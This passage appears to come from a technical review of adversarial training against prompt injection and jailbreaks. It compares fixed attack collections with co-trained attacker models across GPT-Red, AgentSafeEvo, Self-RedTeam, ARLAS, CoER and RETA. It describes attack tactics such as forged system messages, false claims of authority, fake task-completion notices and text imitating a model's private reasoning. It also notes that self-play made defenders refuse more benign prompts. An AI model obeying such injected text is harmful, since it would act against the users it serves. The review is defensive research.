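Training an attacker costs more than reusing existing attacks, so co-training is worthwhile only if it produces a better defender for the same cost. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, one against a fixed attack collection and the other against an attacker that keeps learning. Researchers would then measure both copies' task utility and test them with kinds of attacks that neither was trained on.

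Each of the four main experiments falls short of this in some way:

| System | Defender trains against | Compared with | The same in both | Different or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH-Challenge | Frozen attacker that queries the defender | The model before training | Starting model | No second training method |
| GPT-Red | Trained attacker | Frozen attackers, with and without queries | Tasks and, apparently, starting defender | Computing |
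| Self-RedTeam | Itself in the attacker's role | Fixed prompts | Starting model, source prompts | Number of training examples, usually time |
| AgentSafeEvo | Trained attacker | Frozen attacker without queries | Starting models, source tasks | Computing for the attacker's updates |

Only Self-RedTeam compares a learning attacker with prompts written in advance, and it deals with harmful requests, not prompt injection. In the GPT-Red and AgentSafeEvo comparisons, the frozen attackers still write new attacks throughout training.

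### What a moving opponent costs

Suppose the defender runs eight times on each attack, so that the update can learn from differences between the runs. With a fixed collection, those eight runs take nearly all the computing. If a frozen attacker first tries ten drafts on the defender, the total rises to 18 runs, plus the computing needed to write the drafts. A trained attacker also needs several attempts at the same task for its own update. At ten drafts per attempt, five attempts take 50 runs for the trials alone. With the same computing, a developer could train the defender on several times as many prepared attacks.

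AgentSafeEvo avoids most of this extra computation because its attacker makes no trial runs. The attacker writes five tasks from each starting idea, the defender runs each task eight times, and both models learn from the same 40 runs. The main additional resources are the computation for writing the tasks and updating the attacker, and the attacker's hardware (each role uses four GPUs).

At the other extreme, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI can spread the cost over several products because one trained attacker can write attacks for many defenders. A small laboratory could not afford to train such an attacker.

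### Why a frozen attacker's attacks get harder

In IH-Challenge, published in March 2026, the frozen attacker's attacks become harder during training because it revises any draft that the current defender resists. In the PIN task, a plain order to forget the rule may work early in training, and that message becomes the training example. Once the defender resists such orders, the attacker has to revise further and use a stronger attack that it could already write at the start, perhaps a forged system message.

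Suppose a frozen attacker writes ten drafts, and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 99.9% when $p$ is 0.5, about 40% when $p$ is 0.05, and about 5% when $p$ is 0.005. The attacker therefore keeps producing useful attacks for a while after its first drafts stop working, but eventually almost all of its attacks fail. The developer can then give it more tries or train it to raise $p$.

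The attacker learns from each failure within a rollout, so its drafts are not really independent. Wallace and colleagues measured how much this helps a frozen attacker on IH-Challenge tasks. They compared separate attempts with one continuous session in which the attacker could read earlier results, using the same number of queries for each. The attacker broke more scenarios in the continuous session, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

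Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against such an attacker and mixed in some ordinary tasks to protect its other abilities. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so the share of failures fell by nearly two thirds. The gains varied a good deal between tests, as these scores (in per cent) show:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User contradicts system message, in conversations collected from human attackers | 84 | 95 |
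| Developer contradicts system message, in the same collection | 86 | 86 |
| User contradicts developer message, in TensorTrust | 76 | 91 |
| OpenAI's internal set of indirect injections | 44 | 100 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88 | 91 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 83 | 83 |
| Score for users' preferences in style | 46 | 40 |

The indirect injections resemble those OpenAI found for its Atlas browser and include attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. IH-Challenge contains nothing this elaborate, so the model must have carried over some of what it learned from rules about PINs and banned words. After the training, the model also handled harmful requests better. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's production tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

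A defender that gets a perfect score on a fixed test can still be vulnerable to new attacks. Guo and colleagues then trained an attacker against the finished defender, with the defender's weights frozen. The attacker seldom succeeded at first, but its success rate rose throughout training. It rose more slowly when a second copy of the defender checked each reply for violations.

The main comparison is between GPT-5-Mini before and after training, so these results don't show that a fixed collection would have done worse. Guo and colleagues criticise an earlier method for using fixed attack strings that are less adversarial, but they did not train a second copy of the model on such strings. Part of the improvement may come from the design of the tasks, which could also be used with prepared attacks.

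### Training the attacker as well

Guo and colleagues end by asking what would happen if both sides trained at once, and Wallace and colleagues tried this on the same kind of task. The attacker began as an internal OpenAI model that doesn't refuse requests, and the defender as a smaller GPT-5 model. They compared three opponents for the defender:

- a frozen model that only receives a prompt asking it to write attacks;
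- a frozen model that can also test its drafts on the defender;
- an attacker whose weights change during the run.

The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when it trained against the trained attacker, as measured by average robustness to direct injections kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues present this as curves without final numbers, and they don't say whether the three runs used the same amount of computing. A trained attacker uses more computing for each defender update, so a comparison at equal numbers of updates would favor training against one. The result supports training the attacker when computing is plentiful, as it is at OpenAI, but gives little evidence about how best to use a fixed amount of computing.

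During the run, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it, after which the attacker moved on to another strategy. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, and stronger, more complex attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, appeared only later.

Rises and dips would also appear if the two models were cycling through the same tactics, as in the two-tactic game. Wallace and colleagues' other measurements suggest that cycling was not the main thing happening. They saved versions of both models during the run and played them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attacker had not simply swapped one tactic for another. The defender's robustness to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily while the attacker's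 success rate went up and down.

Attackers seem to benefit too when the defender keeps training. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers were strong mainly against that defender and weaker against others, and they were more likely to settle into a few similar attacks.

AgentSafeEvo (October 2026) reports the numbers missing from the GPT-Red comparison, though for a much smaller model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as the defender, once against a frozen attacker and once against an attacker that also learned, with both attackers starting from the same fine-tuned weights. In the table, the third results column shows the effect of adding only the attacker's learning. The last column shows the results when training also gives extra weight to attacks on which the defender's results vary.

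| Result (%) | Before training | Frozen attacker | Trained attacker | Trained attacker with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1 | 31.0 | 22.9 | 17.8 |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | – | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2 | 6.7 | – | 6.2 |
| AgentDojo, task utility under attack | 53.6 | 61.4 | – | 66.5 |
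| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.7 | 43.7 |
| ToolHop, correct answers | 21.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 48.0 |

Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of unsafe agent behaviour, and MCP Security Bench covers attacks through tool descriptions, parameters and replies. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests. ALFWorld and ToolHop contain no attacks. ALFWorld tests planning in a simulated household, and ToolHop contains questions that require several tools in sequence.

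Training the attacker lowered the attack success rate by 8 percentage points on Agent-SafetyBench and by 6 on MCP Security Bench. Task performance did not fall, and it improved on ALFWorld, perhaps because a better attacker also writes harder tasks. The attacks therefore did not succeed less often simply because the agent did less.

The case is much weaker for indirect injection, which only AgentDojo tests in the table. Training against a frozen attacker cut the attack success rate there from 22.2% to 6.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs. The full method lowered it only slightly further, to 6.2%. Its clearer gain was 5 points of task utility. AgentDojo's standard attacks may be too weak to reveal what the better defender has learned, so a stronger test might separate the two.

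The frozen attacker here is also weaker than the one in IH-Challenge because it can't test drafts on the defender. It works like an unlimited collection of attacks that don't get harder during training. The experiment therefore shows that a learning attacker is better than one that doesn't adapt at all, but a frozen attacker that could query the defender might have closed some of the gap with less compute. Of the four experiments, only the GPT-Red one compares that kind of frozen attacker to a trained one.

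Wang and colleagues also tested saved versions of the attacker and defender against each other, on 100 starting ideas not used in training. Against the untrained defender, the attack success rate rose from 55.8% for the first attacker to 92.6% for the last. Training the defender cut the rate of the last attacker, its training partner, to 49.8%. That is still a high rate for a defender that looked nearly secure on AgentDojo.

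The experiments with the weighting show that attack success rate alone can be misleading. When the researchers applied the weighting only to the attacker's updates, the attack success rate fell further, to 14.1% on Agent-SafetyBench and 28.5% on MCP Security Bench. This version would rank first among the methods by attack success alone, but the agent completed only 29.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than before any training.

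### Self-play and prompts that stay the same

Self-RedTeam comes closest to comparing a trained opponent with a fixed attack collection. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign. In one version, the defender trained on these prompts unchanged. In the other, the same model also played the attacker and rewrote half of the prompts to make them more deceptive. Both versions could include ordinary chat examples to preserve the model's conversational ability.

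The table covers the versions with chat examples. It shows, as percentages, how often the model gave a harmful answer to adversarial prompts from two collections and how often it answered benign prompts made to look harmful. Each cell gives the result for fixed prompts first and for self-play second.

| Starting model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
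|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 94.1 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, guardrails removed | 43.2 / 24.0 | 26.0 / 22.1 | 89.4 / 80.6 |

Self-play did better than training on fixed prompts on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts for all five models. The test prompts were not used in training, but they come from the same source as the prompts the attacker rewrote. On HarmBench the two methods were close, and fixed prompts did slightly better for two models. Self-play also made every model refuse more of the benign prompts, so some of its advantage may come from greater caution.

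Liu and colleagues report twelve measures, including refusals of plainly harmful requests and the quality of ordinary chat. Self-play did better on eight of them for three of the models. The fixed prompts did better on seven for Qwen2.5-7B and on nine for Llama 3.1 8B with its guardrails in place. Each of these two models also had one tie. Many of the differences are tiny, so the counts are only a rough guide.

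Self-play and training on fixed prompts took almost the same time in only one comparison, Llama with chat examples (3 hours 33 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for fixed prompts), and there the fixed prompts did at least as well overall. Self-play was slower in the other comparisons, by 15% for Qwen2.5-7B with chat examples and by nearly half for both models without them.

Llama may have done no better overall with self-play because its attacker was poor. The attacker refused about a quarter of the requests to rewrite a prompt, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacker's role. Copies of Qwen almost never refused. But a poor attacker can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B also did no better overall with self-play.

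The baseline also has a weakness that works in the other direction, because its fixed prompts were apparently undisguised. Self-play added disguised versions and gave the defender 50% more examples. A defender that has seen some disguised requests should do better on a test full of them, even if the disguises never change. WildJailbreak already contains disguised prompts, but Liu and colleagues kept those for testing. Training a third version of the defender on a fixed set of disguised prompts would have shown how much of the improvement requires an opponent that learns.

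New attacks on the finished models also leave it unclear whether self-play works better than training with fixed prompts. The prompt-rewriting method PAIR succeeded 10.8% of the time against the self-play version of Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 21.8% before training. Liu and colleagues did not report the same attack on the version trained with fixed prompts, so the improvement could come from safety training in general.

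Their comparison with attacker-only training is more informative. They classified about 250 attacks from late in each run by tactic, using a published list of 35 tactics. An attacker trained alone used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, in 86% of its attacks. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 30%. A developer who trains an attacker against one frozen model and stores the results may therefore get a large collection of attacks with little variety.

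### Preference training on fixed data

Reinforcement learning is not the only way to use prepared attacks. Meta-SecAlign, the family of Llama models that several trained attackers have broken, learned from preferences. Each example of this kind has a prompt $x$ containing an injection and two answers. The preferred answer $y^+$ does what the user asked, and the rejected answer $y^-$ obeys the injection. The usual loss for such pairs is

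$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from it. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Training needs no attacker, and the defender doesn't have to run through any tasks.

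Training a defender on a fixed collection of attacks can look as good as co-training when the test attacks are also written in advance. In the CODEL experiments, AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 6% of the time, about the same as the 6.2% that Wang and colleagues report for their co-trained defender. The two results come from different models and different selections of attacks, so their similarity is only suggestive.

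Meta-SecAlign does much worse against trained attackers than against fixed attacks, and RL-Hammer broke the smaller version almost every time. Co-trained defenders also do much worse against an attacker trained against them, as AgentSafeEvo's 49.8% shows, so RL-Hammer's result doesn't establish that co-training works where preference training fails. The 49.8% figure comes from a different attacker and different tasks. None of the four experiments includes Meta-SecAlign as a baseline, so they can't show whether a co-trained model of the same size would have resisted RL-Hammer better.

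For harmful requests, Liu and colleagues also tested methods that don't train an attacker model. One of these, CircuitBreaker, uses a fixed set of harmful prompts and changes the model's internal response to them. On Llama 3.1 8B, it let through fewer of the DAN jailbreaks than self-play did (5.0% against 21.3%) and fewer of HarmBench's adversarial prompts (10.5% against 13.8%), but more of WildJailbreak's (31.2% against 19.2%). It also kept slightly more of the model's chat quality. Fixed data can therefore match co-training on a particular model, but CircuitBreaker had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, while self-play worked on both models with the same settings.

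### What fixed collections are good for

A fixed collection of attacks has practical advantages that success rates don't measure. Anyone can repeat the training and check the result. Laboratories that use the same collection can compare their training methods, whereas a learning attacker produces different attacks in every run. A developer can also inspect the attacks before training and remove those that are invalid or that exploit the grader.

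Attack collections also contain ideas that an attacker model might not find on its own. AgentSafeEvo's attacker learned the basics from one before co-training began. The collection covered six types of attack defined by Wang and colleagues, including hidden instructions in tool outputs and exaggerated tool descriptions. The attacks that the model later discovered through reinforcement learning built on these categories.

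Stability is a less certain advantage of fixed data. There is no attacker that can fall into a cycle with the defender or stop producing useful attacks, but the defender can still overfit. In Self-RedTeam, the version trained on fixed prompts quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts and then did worse on WildJailbreak's disguised ones. Liu and colleagues compared eight saved versions from each method, using the Llama model without guardrails. Results varied less across their benchmarks for self-play than for fixed prompts.

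Most of these systems combine prepared and newly written material. Self-RedTeam leaves half of its prompts unchanged so that the defender still sees plain requests. AgentSafeEvo starts from equal numbers of adversarial and benign ideas. A mixture can still fail if its attacks are too alike, as He and colleagues found with those from RL-Hammer.

OpenAI's production training combines a trained attacker with a fixed set of attacks. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red, which had been co-trained with defenders other than GPT-5.6, to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. For one group of attacks, they measured how often each succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This lets OpenAI train the attacker once and filter its attacks before using them, but the stored attacks can't adapt as GPT-5.6 learns to resist them. Wallace and colleagues don't compare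 this approach with co-training GPT-5.6 itself, so we don't know how much robustness it loses, if any.

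## Experiments on keeping the attacks varied

An attacker that earns reward only for success has no reason to keep more than one good tactic. Suppose it can claim an administrator's authority, which works 60% of the time, or present the injected action as a step in the user's task, which works 50% of the time. If it claims authority in a share $q$ of its attacks, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.1q,$$

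which is highest when $q = 1$. Even if the two tactics start out equal, the attacker gets more practice with whichever it happens to use more, so a small early lead tends to grow. This narrowing is called *mode collapse*.

A defender trained on a collapsed attacker's output may get thousands of examples of one tactic and learn only to recognize a warning sign of it. When He and colleagues trained a defender partly on RL-Hammer's repetitive attacks, it became more vulnerable to one unfamiliar family of attacks. It also completed fewer tasks when not under attack (49.5%, down from 61.9%).

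Co-training helps to some extent, because the attacker has to switch tactics once the defender resists the one it uses most. But the attacker may still use only one tactic at a time, and the defender may forget how to resist earlier ones.

### Measuring variety

The cheapest measure uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, co-trained an attacker and a web agent by a method called ARLAS. They measured variety by the average distance between the embeddings $E$ of all the attacks written for a task:

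$$\frac{1}{|E|^2}\sum_{e,\,e' \in E}\big(1-\cos(e,e')\big).$$

This average rose throughout training, but it pooled the attacks of every attacker saved so far. Suppose each saved attacker had collapsed to writing a single text, and any two of these texts were a distance $d$ apart. The pooled average for $k$ attackers would be $d(1-1/k)$, which is zero for one attacker, $0.5d$ for two and $0.9d$ for ten. The average can therefore rise even if each attacker only repeats itself. It is still the right measure for the defender, which trains against the whole pool.

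Embeddings also respond to wording, which can change while the tactic stays the same. A fake notice from a bank and a fake message from a forum moderator share few words, but both claim authority. Two calendar entries might also use different tactics but differ by only one line. In one, the line says that the user's task is over and a new one has begun, while in the other it lists the injected action among the things still to do. A defender might resist one and obey the other.

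Counting the types of strategy used is a more relevant measure of variety. Liu and colleagues did this for Self-RedTeam with a published list of 35 tactics. However, a fixed list leaves out tactics that nobody has thought of yet, and the count depends on how finely the list divides the tactics. A tactic that never works also counts as much as one that always works.

A third measure is whether an attack that breaks one defender also breaks another. If it doesn't, the attacker may have found a weakness particular to its target. But the attack may have failed because the second defender is stronger, or by chance, since models sample their actions at random. This measure would also miss the variety in an attacker's tactics if it had ten different ones that all worked on every defender.

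### Saved earlier attackers

ARLAS keeps a copy of the attacker from every training iteration. Each time the agent attempts a task, the program picks one of these copies at random to attack it, so the agent keeps facing old tactics. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, because otherwise it could earn reward with attacks that work only on outdated agents. Picking from all the copies makes the agent's training more varied without making any single attacker more varied. It also means that by the fifteenth iteration the newest attacker supplies only about one attack in fifteen.

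The attacks are all meant to make the agent leak invented personal data, such as a password. The attacker adds text at a random place on every page the agent reads. The table shows how often, in per cent, agents based on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, leaked the data on new BrowserGym tasks, and how often AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against them.

| How the agent trained | Attacker from the run without saved copies | ARLAS's last attacker | AgentDojo |
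|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11 | 55 | 6.3 |
| On tasks without attacks | 13 | 48 | 8.0 |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method | 7 | 45 | 5.4 |
| Against the latest attacker only | 10 | 41 | 6.6 |
| Against a frozen attacker that revises its failures | 9 | 39 | 6.5 |
| Against all saved attackers (ARLAS) | 6 | 34 | 5.4 |

Training against saved attackers worked better than training against the latest one in all three tests. The attacker from the other run succeeded 6% of the time against the defender trained on saved attackers, compared with 10% against the defender it had trained with. But the differences on AgentDojo are small, and SPAG did as well there without saved attackers. Wang and colleagues' claim that the population of attackers is critical to robustness therefore seems too strong.

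The two runs also differed in attacker strength as well as variety, and the difference in strength could explain the gap between the agents by itself. ARLAS's last attacker broke the untrained agent 55% of the time, whereas the attacker from the run without saved copies did so only 11% of the time. That is less than the 16% ARLAS's attacker reached before any reinforcement learning. With Qwen3 14B as the agent, training brought no gain against the last attacker, which broke the untrained agent 12% of the time and the trained one 17%.

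In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) save earlier versions of both the attacker and the defender. The attacker can inject text several times during one task and change its approach after seeing what the agent does. Of the training runs with injections, 40% pair the latest attacker with the latest defender, 25% pair the latest defender with an old attacker, 25% pair the latest attacker with an old defender, and 10% pair the latest defender with a fixed template.

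CoER keeps only four old versions of each side in use at once, and prefers those that have earned the most reward. It doesn't check whether they differ from one another, so the four old attackers could in principle all use the same tactic.

Zhang and colleagues tested this design by measuring how often the defender completed the user's task without also carrying out the attacker's. The rate was 51.7% with no old opponents, 52.7% when only the attacker faced them, and 54.1% when both did. When only the defender faced them, which is the arrangement closest to ARLAS, the rate was 52.2%, almost no benefit. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,187 test cases, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could account for much of the improvement.

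The attacker seems to have benefited more from training against old defenders than from the defender training against old attackers. Among runs in which an injection reached the untrained defender, the attacker succeeded in 58.2% when only the defender had trained against old opponents, 63.1% when only the attacker had, and 65.7% when both had.

The last stage of CoER reuses the saved attackers against two much stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and keeps runs in which the strong model resists the attack and finishes the task. The defender then learns to imitate 5,760 of these demonstrations, including some in which no attack appeared. This cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 0.2%, a far larger effect than the old opponents had.

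To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues varied the defender's starting point and the attacks used to collect the demonstrations, while keeping the strong models and the amount of data the same. The table gives percentages. Its last column shows the share of cases in which at least one of eight attempts by four saved attackers succeeded.

| Defender before the demonstrations | Attacks in the demonstrations | Attack success, one attempt | User's task done safely | Broken within eight attempts |
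|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed templates | 15.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Untrained | Saved attackers | 6.0 | 67.0 | 12.0 |
| Co-trained | Fixed templates | 9.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
| Co-trained | Saved attackers | 0.3 | 75.4 | 5.0 |

Imitating good behaviour under fixed templates brought an untrained defender to 15.0%, better than co-training alone. Demonstrations that used saved attackers worked better still from both starting points. However, the test attacker came from the same co-training run as the saved attackers, so the defenders in the second and fourth rows had learned from attacks much like the test attacks.

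Results with a different attacker suggest that this familiarity matters a lot. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 wrote and adapted the attacks, co-training lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to 15.8%. With the demonstrations, the rate was only slightly lower, at 14.1%. The demonstrations had almost eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker, but most of that gain did not carry over to attacks by GPT-5.4.

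Some methods save the attacks instead of the attacker models. Hashmi and colleagues store old attacks and run them again on the current agent to see which still work. Yang and colleagues have their attacker model combine and alter earlier attacks as well as write new ones. Stored text takes much less space than a stored attacker model, but the model can adapt its tactic to a task it has never seen.

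### Many defenders

A second way to encourage variety is to train one attacker against several defenders. Suppose one defender resists false claims of authority and another resists invented task steps. An attacker that uses only one of these tactics beats only one defender. If the attacker can test a draft before submitting it, it can find out which defender it is facing and choose the tactic that works, so it earns more reward by keeping both. This works only if the defenders have different weaknesses. If a single attack beats them all, the attacker still does best by using it every time.

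The reward also has to come from one defender at a time. RL-Hammer sends the same text to two targets and gives the highest reward when the attack succeeds on both, which encourages attacks that work on every target.

Wallace and colleagues report that preliminary runs with one defender often ended in mode collapse, and that adding many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weaknesses. In an early run, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent.

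This is reasonable evidence about the attacker, although it has the weaknesses of any transfer measure. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the runs that collapsed. The nine defenders also never learned from the attacks, so the experiment can't show whether the more varied attacker would have produced a more robust defender. Their evidence for variety within a single environment is their own reading of GPT-Red's attacks, which they found strongly diverse. They also found that examples or general advice about strategy could steer the attacker, so a developer could ask it for tactics it rarely uses.

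In matches between saved versions of GPT-Red's attackers and defenders, later attackers beat nearly every defender more often than earlier attackers did. This is mainly evidence of strength rather than variety, because one attack that fooled every defender would give the same result. ARLAS shows a similar pattern. Its successive attackers broke the untrained agent 2%, 16%, 29%, 44% and 55% of the time, and the final agent 3%, 11%, 19%, 25% and 37% of the time.

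Wallace and colleagues' finding that attackers trained against a fixed defender were narrower is more informative about variety. It fits the idea that an attacker can keep exploiting one weakness if its target never changes, but the paper gives no data for the result.

### A reward for new strategies

Developers can also reward the attacker directly for varying its attacks. An early example is *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). Wallace and colleagues place it among earlier methods that either prompted an attacker or trained one on narrow goals in few environments.

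He and colleagues designed a more elaborate reward for their method, RETA, which first trains an attacker against a frozen model and then trains a defender on the attacks it found. They wanted to compare strategies instead of wording, so they keep a *dictionary* of 32 strategy elements, each with a vector and a plain description. One element is pretending that the user's task is finished, and another is presenting the injected action as an item on the agent's list of things to do. Each new attack goes through these steps:

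1. The program inserts the attack and runs the frozen model. If the attack works, it joins the collection that will train the defender.
2. A small language model names the strategy and explains in a few words how it works. An embedding model turns this explanation, not the attack itself, into a vector $x$.
3. The program looks for a few dictionary elements that together come close to $x$.
4. A judge model reads the descriptions of those elements and scores from 1 to 5 how well they explain the attack.
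5. A score of $s$ earns the attacker a diversity reward of $1 - (s-1)/4$. An attack that the dictionary explains completely earns 0, and one that it can't explain earns 1.
6. Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary. It uses the original strategies and every successful attack so far that scored 1 or 2 when it first appeared.

The last step makes novelty temporary. Once a new strategy is in the dictionary, repeating it earns little. To build the dictionary, the program puts the vectors for the known strategies into a matrix $X$ and solves

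$$\min_{V,\,A}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - VA\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A\rVert_1,$$

with a limit on the length of each element. The columns of $V$ are the elements, and $A$ records how much of each one every strategy uses. The first term asks for an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in $A$, which pushes most of them to zero, so that each strategy uses only a few elements and near-duplicates share the same ones.

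RETA gives more weight to success than to diversity, because otherwise the attacker could earn a high reward with original attacks that don't work. The diversity measure depends on the small model's explanations and the judge's scores, and the attacker could learn to exploit mistakes in either.

To test the reward, He and colleagues trained one attacker with it and one without. They divided each run into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. They then tested each defender with ChatInject, a family of attacks that imitates chat formatting and was not used in training. They also used a separate, fixed dictionary to measure how familiar the strategies were, from 0 (new) to 1 (fully explained).

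| | Familiarity, first phase | Familiarity, last phase | ChatInject success, first phase (%) | ChatInject success, last phase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20 | 25 |
| With the diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50 | 20 |

With the reward, the attacks became less familiar and the defenders became more robust, while without it the attacks became slightly more familiar and the defenders slightly less robust. But the defenders' final rates differ by only 5 points, and most of the improvement in the second row comes from its very bad start. In the first phase, the two sets of attacks were almost equally familiar, yet ChatInject broke one of the resulting defenders 20% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Something other than measured variety must have caused that difference.

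### Varied starting examples

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen tactics that the attacker sometimes tries, so several methods first train the attacker to imitate a range of working attacks. ARLAS collected 10,000 practice runs from larger models and kept the successful ones. RETA's attacker starts from six families of handwritten attacks. CoER used two strong models to produce 3,995 successful attack conversations. Its attacker learned from every message in them, including early failed attempts, so that it would also learn how to revise its attacks.

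These examples make attackers stronger. In CoER, imitation alone raised the attacker's success rate against the untrained defender from 38.8% to 49.6%, and co-training raised it to 65.7%. It is unclear whether the variety of the examples matters, because none of the three papers compares them with an equally large set that uses only one tactic. Zhang and colleagues plot the embeddings of their attacks, but only as a qualitative view.

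### Variety or strength

None of these studies shows that measured variety, as opposed to attack strength, makes a defender more robust. A direct test would train two copies of a defender on different collections of attacks, one using a single tactic and the other using ten, and then test both on tactics found in neither. The two collections would have the same number of attacks and the same success rate against the untrained defender. OpenAI already measures how often some of GPT-Red's stored attacks succeed, so it could probably match two collections this way.

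Other results from RETA suggest that variety alone is not enough. The six families of handwritten attacks vary in type but are weak, each succeeding against the undefended model between about 6% and 17% of the time. A defender trained by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone still obeyed 26.0% of unfamiliar handwritten attacks, compared with 33.3% before training. The rate was 4.2% when the attacks came from the trained attacker, which was rewarded for both success and novelty. The defender trained partly on RL-Hammer's attacks, which earned no reward for novelty, obeyed 19.6%. But that defender learned by imitating safe runs instead of by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

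A defender can also learn more from the same narrow attacks. He and colleagues returned to the defender they had trained partly on RL-Hammer's attacks and taught it to check, before each action, whether that action followed from the user's request. Unfamiliar handwritten attacks then succeeded 4.2% of the time. An automated search for new attacks still succeeded 27.5% of the time, down from 40.0%.

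## What the attacker knows and how capable it is

An attacker may beat a defender because it has more information, gets more tries, or is a more capable model. A success rate alone doesn't separate these advantages. For example, a developer's attacker that reads the Atlas agent's private reasoning could break the agent half the time, while a stranger sending emails without that access may succeed much less often.

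### What the attacker sees

Suppose the attacker tries two drafts of the resignation email and the agent sends no letter either time. An attacker that sees only the outcome can't tell which draft came closer to working. A record of the agent's actions might show that it opened a blank message after reading the second draft and then stopped. Its private reasoning might show which phrase it flagged as suspicious. Token probabilities show how close each draft came to working. If the agent ignored the first draft with 99.9% probability and the second with 80%, the second needs less work. With the agent's weights, the attacker can estimate which changes to the text would help most before trying any of them.

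The table compares eight attackers. "Tries" means chances to test an attack and revise it before the final version.

| Attacker | Information | Tries | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Latest user message, original tool output, judges' feedback; sometimes the full run, often token probabilities | A limited number | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI's Atlas attacker | Full run, including private reasoning | Several | A frontier OpenAI model |
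| IH-Challenge | High-priority instructions, pass or fail, diagnostics; sometimes a reply | A fixed limit | OpenAI model without guardrails, frozen |
| CoER | The agent's visible actions, nearby tool text, its own earlier injections | One injection per insertion point, revised along the way | Same 9B model as the defender |
| AgentSafeEvo | The scenario it builds on, then a reward | None | Same 8B model as the defender |
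| RL-Hammer | The attack goal, then a reward | None | 8B Llama model |
| PISmith | The goal and the user's task, then a reward | None | 4B Qwen model |
| AutoInject | The goal and the user's task, then success and a comparison with its best attempt | Up to 260, with training in between | 1.5B Qwen model |

None of these attackers uses the defender's weights, although OpenAI lists access to them among the advantages it eventually wants to exploit fully. Access to the weights helps if the method uses them well, but it doesn't guarantee a better attack. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with GCG, which uses the weights, on two small open models. AutoInject succeeded 42.5% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 35.0% against Gemma3-4B, compared with 23.0% and 20.2% for GCG. GCG was looking for text that makes a model start to agree, which doesn't ensure that the model calls the right tool with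 the right details. But against Shilov and colleagues' attention gates, an attack that used the weights did far better than any of their trained attackers.

### Why developers give their attackers more than outsiders have

Outside attackers have advantages that a training run lacks, because there are many of them, they can work for months, and only one has to succeed. A developer can compensate by giving its own attacker better information. OpenAI's attacker can read Atlas's private reasoning, which users can't see, and the company says this "asymmetric advantage" improves the attacker's odds of finding flaws before outsiders do. It also says that a full record of the run gives the attacker richer feedback than a pass or fail.

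Assuming a well-informed attacker is also cautious, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret fails once the design leaks. He et al. assume that an attacker knows every technical detail of a defence except its secret credentials, and in training they give their attacker access to the agent's whole context, including the system prompt.

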